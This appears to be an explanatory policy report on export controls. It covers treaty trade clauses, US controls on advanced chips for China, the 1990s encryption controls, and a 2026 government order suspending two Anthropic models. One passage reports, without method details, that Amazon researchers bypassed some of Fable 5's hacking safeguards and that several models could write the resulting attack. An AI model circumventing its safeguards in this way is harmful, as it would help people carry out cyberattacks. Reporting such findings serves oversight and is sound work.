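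The timing is ambiguous too. Taiwan's halon and CFC deadlines took effect after Britain and the United States had come to favour a reading under which the trade bans did not apply to it. This weakens the case that trade was the main reason Taiwan complied. But Taiwan could not be sure that the reading would last, and Fletcher's argument shows that governments had another way to restrict trade. Fear for its exports and a wish for recognition probably both mattered, but the evidence does not show which mattered more.

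The chemical certificates are better evidence of what motivated companies. Importers could buy Schedule 3 chemicals from China without an official certificate, or from elsewhere with one, and Taiwanese officials said the easier paperwork was part of China's appeal. Importers who applied to the trade bureau for a certificate therefore probably did so because their suppliers required it. The government was more willing than importers to accept oversight, and its officials were open to foreign inspections that would have gone well beyond the certificates.

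North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the same trade rules apply to it. South Korea has estimated that the North holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Washington Times (2011) described a leaked cable from April 2008 in which the United States urged China to investigate a possible export of a weapons precursor to North Korea. The cable shows that the United States was relying on another member to enforce the rules, but it does not prove that a shipment took place.

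The comparison with Taiwan is imperfect, because North Korea trades much less and has long been under other sanctions. Its government also wants the weapons, whereas the convention seems to have required little more than paperwork from Taiwan. North Korea did join the ozone treaty, which didn't require it to give up weapons and gave it later deadlines and access to the fund because it is a developing country. Its record there is still patchy, and a recent agenda of the treaty's compliance committee lists it for follow-up on data reporting, according to the Ozone Secretariat. A trade clause is therefore more likely to change a government's policy when the government values the trade more than the policy.

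### When a trade cut-off works

A cut-off puts more pressure on an exporting country as more of its customers join the treaty, an effect the OECD calls an accelerator. Suppose a country sells $100 million of refrigerators a year, spread evenly across ten markets, and replacing CFCs would cost it $40 million a year. If three of those markets close, it loses $30 million a year and is better off continuing to use CFCs. If five close, it loses $50 million a year and is better off switching.

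An outsider that needs to buy something is harder to pressure, because one willing supplier may be enough. Most of the world had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2007, but China alone could keep Taiwan supplied. Enforcement by the largest suppliers therefore matters more than the number of members. The United States has tried to solve this problem for advanced chips by extending its controls to foreign factories.

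Customs officers must also be able to identify the restricted goods. They can recognise a refrigerator and test a drum of chemicals, but they cannot tell whether a manufacturer used CFCs to clean a circuit board. Rules on mixtures need a cut-off point. In 2001, the United States did not restrict trade in mixtures containing less than 25% of a Schedule 3 chemical, which exempted many ordinary products but required exporters to know their exact composition. Model weights would be much harder to stop at a border, since anyone can download them without going through customs.

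Finally, an outsider has no commercial reason to comply unless complying restores its trade. The ozone treaty provides for this in paragraph 8, although Taiwan's disputed status made that provision difficult to use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Taiwan kept importing Schedule 3 chemicals by giving certificates to the members that required them. But no certificate or inspection could restore the Schedule 2 trade unless the members changed their rules or agreed to treat Taiwan as a member.

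## Advanced chips: how US export controls reach foreign companies

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea, where US law does not normally apply. If the United States had restricted only goods leaving its own ports, Chinese companies could have bought chips from those factories. It therefore claims authority over many chips made abroad, on the grounds that the factories use American machines and software. As a result, a Taiwanese company may need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, to ship a Taiwanese chip to China.

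### How US law claims a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The chips will go straight to a data centre in China. Neither company is American, and the chips never enter the United States.

US law can apply to a foreign product because of its American content. The threshold is usually 25% of the product's value, or 10% if it is going to a country such as Iran or North Korea. Only controlled content counts, meaning parts or software that would need a licence to be sent to that destination separately. A $10,000 server with $3,000 of such parts is over the threshold. The Shenzhen chip, worth perhaps $1,000 with $20 of American content, is far below it. For a few sensitive products the threshold is zero, so any controlled American part brings them under US rules.

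The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made rather than what is in it. It can cover a chip if the maker used certain American technology or software directly, or if the factory's main equipment is a product of such technology. Advanced foundries buy machines from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most chip designers use American software. Nearly every advanced chip therefore meets at least one of these conditions, however small the American share of its value. The advanced computing version of the rule also requires a minimum level of performance, and it applies whatever country the chip is going to.

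Whether a chip that falls under US rules needs a licence depends on its performance, its destination and its user. A powerful AI chip bound for China needs one. A weaker chip often does not, unless someone involved in the sale is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence. An ordinary listing covers only products that already fall under US rules. For some listed companies, including Huawei, BIS has added a special version of the foreign direct product rule that brings many more foreign-made chips under US rules.

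A foundry that ships without a licence risks heavy fines. Losing access to American machines, spare parts and software would be worse, because the foundry could not run its most advanced factories for long without them.

The foundry also has to know who the chip is for, and this is the weak point of the controls. In 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, Taiwan's largest foundry, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC had made a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese company that denied any dealings with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. BIS also told foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless there is evidence otherwise. A November 2026 rule made this presumption harder to overcome for chips from designers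 that BIS has not approved, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Shenzhen company could now struggle to get even a harmless advanced chip made in Taiwan without an American licence.

### Huawei loses its foundry

BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List in May 2019, after American prosecutors accused it of evading sanctions on Iran. American suppliers then needed licences to sell to Huawei, but TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips because they contained too little American content to require a licence. In May 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made to Huawei's designs with American software or equipment. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips, so in August BIS extended the rule again, to almost any chip made with American technology if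 Huawei was a party to the sale.

TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders after the May rule and stopped shipping in mid-September. It clearly would not have stopped without the rule, since Huawei was one of its largest customers and TSMC supplied it until the legal deadline. TSMC lost little because other customers took up the capacity, and its revenue kept growing. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand while it was short of chips.

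In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. The chip came later than one from TSMC would have and probably cost more to make, but it showed that cutting Huawei off from TSMC was not enough. The United States also had to limit what Chinese foundries could make.

### From one company to a whole country

The controls of 7 October 2022 covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). They applied to China as a whole, so even a Chinese developer with no connection to the army or Huawei lost access to the best chips.

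Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most leading AI models, responded by designing versions for China just below the limits. One of these, the H800, calculated as fast as Nvidia's best chip for most AI work but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model. In October 2023, BIS replaced the limit on data exchange with measures based on processing performance, which covered the H800, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip called the H20. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In December, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China.

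These reversals make the effect of the controls hard to measure. Chinese developers were using chips bought under several sets of limits, and often stockpiled more before the next restriction.

### What ASML and Japan were compelled to do, and what they agreed to

Chipmaking requires machines from several countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. It also makes most of the advanced machines of the previous type, which use deep ultraviolet light. Japanese companies, including Tokyo Electron and Nikon, make other essential equipment. If American toolmakers alone had stopped selling to China, the Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken some of their business.

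US law directly compelled part of ASML's response. The October 2022 rules restricted American citizens and residents, including those working for foreign companies, from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

The Dutch and Japanese governments imposed most of the limits on the chipmaking machines themselves, using their own laws. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. In January 2023, the two governments reached an unpublished understanding with the United States. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September.

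The Dutch and Japanese governments knew that the United States could act without them. In October 2023, it extended its controls to some older ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories if they had any American content, unless the exporting country had an equivalent control. The Netherlands took over the licensing of those machines the following September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended US controls over foreign chipmaking equipment. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own, but not Taiwan or South Korea. Japan and the Netherlands therefore kept control of their own licences, but they agreed to restrict exports under some pressure.

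ASML continued to sell less advanced machines to China, which provided more than a third of its revenue in 2024. SMIC can make advanced chips with deep ultraviolet machines by printing a layer in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more of the chips.

### The rules at the end of 2026

A direct sale of advanced chips to China needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for certain chips, roughly up to the level of the H200. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, caps sales of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. A company that sells 600,000 of a chip in the United States, for example, can send at most 300,000 to China and Macau. The buyer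 must also screen its customers to prevent barred companies from using the chips remotely.

Chinese companies cannot avoid the licence requirement by having chips delivered to a foreign subsidiary. This has been the case since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes confusion about this after May 2025, when the US government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security settled the question in May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

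Renting was still a way round the rules. A Chinese developer could use restricted chips over the internet while they stayed in a foreign company's data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS issued a rule against this that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, its main provisions are:

- **Data centres anywhere in the world:** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will be used in a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
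- **Later changes of use:** The requirement also applies if the data centre's owner takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.
- **Existing services:** Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- **Five more countries:** Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

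The computing limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer's work across several buildings.

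According to the law firm, the rule's licence requirement applies to the chips, so a company that only logs in remotely is not exporting anything. Some reports instead describe the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. On the firm's reading, BIS has strong leverage over data centres that want to buy more American chips, but less over those that already have all the chips they need. The firm also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them.

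The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The rules for Chinese subsidiaries are less settled. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on listed companies to firms they own at least half of. It suspended this change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) under a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Unless BIS extended the suspension, the change applies again.

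Congress has considered two bills that would go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would bring cloud access under export law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to time how quickly a chip answers a signal from a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Like the DNA screening bills, each bill will lapse unless it is enacted by January 2027.

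### Where the "five percent" figure comes from

People often claim that China has only five percent as much computing power as the United States. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, attribute the claim to remarks that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made to investors in May 2026. The best source is a Chinese transcript of the meeting, hosted by the financial website Gelonghui. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reports that the transcript leaked in July and that DeepSeek did not confirm it was genuine.

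In the transcript, Liang says that "we" are one to two years behind the United States but have done the work with one-twentieth of its computing power. He was describing how much computing Chinese developers, or perhaps DeepSeek alone, had used to get this far, not how much China owns, so the transcript does not support the claim as people usually repeat it. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, by Zhang for the financial news service Yicai, also reports the figure as computing used, and applies it to DeepSeek. Even for DeepSeek, the figure is rough, since Liang also gave the lag as 12 to 18 months and as 6 to 12 months in the same answer.

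China's share of the hardware may be higher. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, which would make China's total a fifth of the American one. But the survey covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide theirs. Cheung and Wang put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for the four biggest American technology companies and under $40 billion for comparable Chinese ones, about 11% as much. Chinese buyers probably get less computing power for their money, so the ratio for computing power could be below 11%, but the spending figures don't establish that.

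Liang gave more useful figures for his own company, DeepSeek. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting research experiments. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000, or 8% of that 200,000.

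The export controls explain only part of this shortage. Liang blamed both lower investment and the difficulty of buying chips, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives the same two causes. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Liang also had a reason to emphasise hardware, since he was asking investors for money to buy it.

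### Smuggled chips and rented ones

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The estimates cover different periods and rely on indirect evidence, but they at least suggest that smuggling is large enough to affect what Chinese developers can train. In the leaked transcript, Liang mentions that DeepSeek can buy some "non-compliant" cards, but he does not say what rule they break.

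Prosecutions cover far fewer chips. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or half a percent of a million. A case from early 2026 concerns about $2.5 billion of servers, closer in scale to the estimates. House Democrats are seeking records to find out whether officials mishandled a diversion investigation involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

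Renting foreign chips was easier than smuggling them because no hardware had to cross a border. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. If that is accurate, Chinese customers were renting or planning to rent on a large scale, and some of the cost of stopping them falls on cloud companies elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and use foreign data centres mostly to run them, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

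### Whether the controls slow China or help it replace American chips

Supporters of the controls argue that advanced AI needs so much computing that a shortage of chips must slow a developer down. Anthropic argues that tighter controls now could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, while looser ones would let China compete near the frontier. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies to sell models, so it would benefit commercially from tighter controls. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, has no such interest, but he largely agrees that the shortage slows developers. He told investors that DeepSeek sized its models to fit the chips it had, and that it was still far from the point where a larger model would stop being better.

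Critics point out that Chinese models have nearly caught up despite the controls. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a Stanford University study concluded China appeared to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead". In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says the effort to slow China has failed at many levels and has seriously damaged American companies' research budgets and supply chains. In the same article, Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research calls the controls partly successful. She thinks they have hurt China's ability to make chips cheaply and in quantity, but that many restricted chips still get in.

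The small gap between Chinese models and the leading ones is weaker evidence that export controls have failed than it looks. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy chips freely, and smuggled chips and rented computing let them avoid part of the restriction. But their progress shows that a developer can stay within months of the leaders with much less computing, so chip controls cannot by themselves keep a dangerous ability out of published models for long.

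Liang's remarks support the critics on substitution. He said that replacing Nvidia would be hard if Chinese companies could buy its chips normally, but that everyone now has to make domestic chips work. He expects the software problems to be solved within a year. Publishing model weights may also help, because it lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to run a popular model well, as Cheung and Wang explain.

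However, Liang estimates that Huawei will probably make too few chips to meet demand through 2028. He also estimates that Huawei is about two years behind and that it takes four of its 950s to match one GB300. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) also found that Chinese hardware was improving but faced major bottlenecks. Refusing to sell Nvidia chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while restricting ASML's machines makes it harder for China to meet that demand. The case for the chip controls therefore depends heavily on the equipment controls, and on Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

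It is less certain that a chip shortage encourages open releases. Cheung and Wang see open weights as a deliberate response to the shortage, because developers around the world can improve a published model and run it on their own hardware. But Liang says openness was part of DeepSeek's purpose from the start. A product director at Z.ai gave commercial reasons, including that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service. ByteDance has kept its main models closed under the same export controls. The shortage probably makes publishing more attractive to some companies but does not force any to do it.

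Controls could also give the United States something to trade. The 2025 truce is some evidence for this, since the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries and China suspended its rare-earth controls. But China had restricted rare earths partly in retaliation, so the United States was making a concession to remove a problem that its own controls had helped create. Neither government has publicly offered easier access to chips in return for limits on releasing dangerous models. Such an offer would appeal to China only while American chips remain hard to replace.

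### Training new models and running published ones

A chip shortage limits training most. A developer needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, plus many more for the experiments that come first. Renting or smuggling that many is hard to hide. A developer without enough chips must train a smaller model, wait longer or find a more efficient method. Chip controls can therefore delay the next dangerous open-weight model, especially if it needs a much larger training run than the last one.

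Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, but a single server with eight H200s has enough memory to run it, since its 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Those eight chips provide about 1% of the computing that triggers the November rule, so the rule would not stop a Chinese company from renting that server abroad.

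Running a model at scale still takes many chips, whether the user is a company serving millions of customers or an attacker running thousands of copies at once. Zheng reports that chip shortages are limiting how quickly Chinese companies can expand their services to meet demand. An attacker who needs only one copy is much harder to stop by restricting chips. The US rules also restrict chips by the nationality of the company using them, so a person in Europe or the United States can still download a Chinese model and run it on legally bought hardware.

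## Export controls on software: encryption in the 1990s and AI models in 2026

The United States tried to control exports of software that anyone could copy long before it worried about AI models. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the US Munitions List, which mostly covers weapons, included strong encryption software, so exporting it required a State Department licence. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the police feared that criminals would use encryption to conceal their communications.

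In June 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people email encryption even an intelligence agency would struggle to break. A friend posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible illegal export, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then people around the world were using PGP, and convicting him would not have removed the copies they already had.

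Starting in 1994, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) distributed later versions and asked people to confirm, before downloading, that the export rules allowed them to have the program. The check relied on people answering honestly, and the new versions spread abroad as the old one had.

### Printing the code

Officials did not claim authority over printed books. In 1994, the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with many pages of encryption code, without a licence, but needed one to export a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn sued and lost in a federal district court.

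PGP's supporters took advantage of the distinction between printed and electronic code. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, Zimmermann's company printed the code of version 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages. Over 70 volunteers in Europe spent more than 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting errors, then released a version of PGP whose code had left the United States legally. A large AI model would be harder to print. At two characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek's V3 would fill about 450 million pages.

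Companies that sold encryption commercially had fewer options. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a weaker version abroad with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys in the American version had about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In August 1995, a French researcher took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, mostly using idle time on about 120 ordinary workstations.

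The controls therefore mainly affected companies with products to sell. Foreign competitors filled part of the gap. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The weak export keys also stayed in common software long after anyone needed them, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make some browsers use them.

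### Two lawsuits over whether code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented and its source code. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. He argued that source code is a language in which programmers exchange ideas, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that made him get official permission before speaking. American courts rarely accept prior restraints under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

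A federal appeals court agreed with him by two votes to one in May 1999. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court review of their decisions. The full court then withdrew the ruling by agreeing to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the main question.

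Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued because he wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In April 2000, another appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code makes computers do things, so the government may regulate it for a sufficiently important reason. The rules had changed by then too, and the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were lawful. In 2001, a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

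These rulings protect code less than people often suppose, because a court can call a program speech and still let the government restrict it for what it does. Model weights may have a weaker claim to protection than source code, since no programmer can read 671 billion numbers and learn an idea from them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. Based on the 1999 ruling, these would include clear criteria, a deadline for licensing decisions and quick court review.

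The developers and users of the encryption program PGP never accepted the export limits, and the US government relaxed them in stages. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls at the end of 1996. In January 2000, the department let programmers post encryption source code publicly if they told the government where to find it, and let companies sell most consumer products abroad after a single review. Lawsuits against the controls probably contributed to these changes, but software companies had also been losing sales, and many members of Congress supported the companies.

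### The published exclusion

Much of this freedom now depends on section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. Unclassified software or technology counts as published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit. Published material generally falls outside the regulations, so the developer needs no licence and doesn't have to check who downloads it.

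There are two exceptions to the rule that publishing software frees it from export controls. Published encryption source code can still require a notice to the government, but since 2021 only if it uses non-standard methods. Since 2020, the regulations have also covered certain files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The gun exception shows that BIS can control a particular kind of dangerous file even after someone publishes it. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of models with dangerous abilities. American developers might obey it, though they could also challenge it as a restriction on speech. A Chinese developer could ignore it unless some other part of US law covered its model.

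### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the first US export control on model weights in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created category 4E091 on the Commerce Department's control list for advanced models whose weights were not public. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the category covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse licences by default. DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly 3 × 10^24 calculations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models made abroad. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a warning sign for cloud companies, a customer from certain countries wanting to train a model large enough to fall into the category.

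Published weights stayed exempt. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. A developer with a model above the threshold needed a licence to send the weights privately to a partner in a restricted country, but could post them publicly without one. The exemption does little to protect against misuse, but it makes more sense in terms of enforcement, since a government cannot contain a file after publication.

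Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told his officials not to enforce it. The category remained in the regulations, unenforced, until the November 2026 chip rule formally removed it, although many accounts date the repeal to the May 2025 announcement. The category was still in the regulations when the government first restricted an AI model, but the government relied on other powers.

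### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to an official cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release before turning to export controls. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

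On the evening of 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, the company would need a licence to export either model to any country or to provide it to any "'foreign person' wherever located". The term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

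Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. MIT had faced a similar problem with PGP and had relied on people's own answers. Anthropic was much less able to accept a user's word because it faced criminal penalties and was under orders that named its product.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In the company's later tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws. All the models it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot, could also write the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published no evidence of its own. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing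 Fable 5 denied no one the ability shown in the report. Officials may instead have feared that a broader bypass would follow and expose everything Mythos 5 could do.

### The legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence from then on, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to stop exports to the whole world.

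Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. That risk hardly seems to justify requiring a licence for a hospital in Denmark, and Lutnick did not specify what military-intelligence use concerned him.

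Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him about this on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether the department followed the law's procedure for identifying emerging technologies, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability. Kessler answered some of these questions in July, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other departments had conducted no review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

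### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Whether anything is exported when a hosted model answers a question depends on what the government claims to control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controlling the weights, particular answers, and access to the model as a whole.

The weights fit export law best, because they are something that someone can send or steal. Controlling them would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them, but it would affect foreign engineers at American AI companies, including some of the people who would have to repair the safeguards. This is because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

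A model's individual answers can also fall under export law. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyber weapon could meet that definition whether a person or a model wrote them. An article in Just Security argues that existing law clearly allows controls on AI outputs. That would support requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but most questions people ask a model don't involve controlled items. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

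The weakest of these theories is that access as a whole is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it treated the use of software over the internet as a service rather than an export. The pending Remote Access Security Act would also be unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote use.

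The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a developer can use enough answers to reproduce much of what a model can do, providing them is a little like handing over the technology. But the regulations already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. In that similar case, the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to make ordinary use an export.

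The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the published exclusion because it had distributed the models widely. This is less convincing because Anthropic had sold access to the public while keeping the weights secret, so the exclusion might cover at most some of the models' answers.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted and left the court with less reason to rule, as the relaxed encryption rules had in the Bernstein case. The November rule on rented chips avoids the question of remote access by licensing the hardware, which may suggest that officials did not want to rely on the legal theory they had used in June.

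### How the order ended, and what it changed

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models and that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, possibly because access to Mythos 5 was at first limited to a set of American organisations.

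In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. It also promised designated officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. The company presents these steps partly as a continuation of earlier cooperation, so not all of them were concessions, but it agreed to them while its newest product was off the market.

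The order also influenced other companies. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show a model to the government up to 30 days before release. On 26 June, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) identifies a similar restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Although the arrangement is voluntary, a developer that declines can expect a letter. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

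As of early December 2026, the control list has no category specifically for model weights, and Congress has not enacted the bill on remote access. The government therefore has no general rule for hosted models, only the power it claimed in June to restrict them one company at a time. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) thinks rules written for things that cross borders may never work well for abilities that people use remotely.

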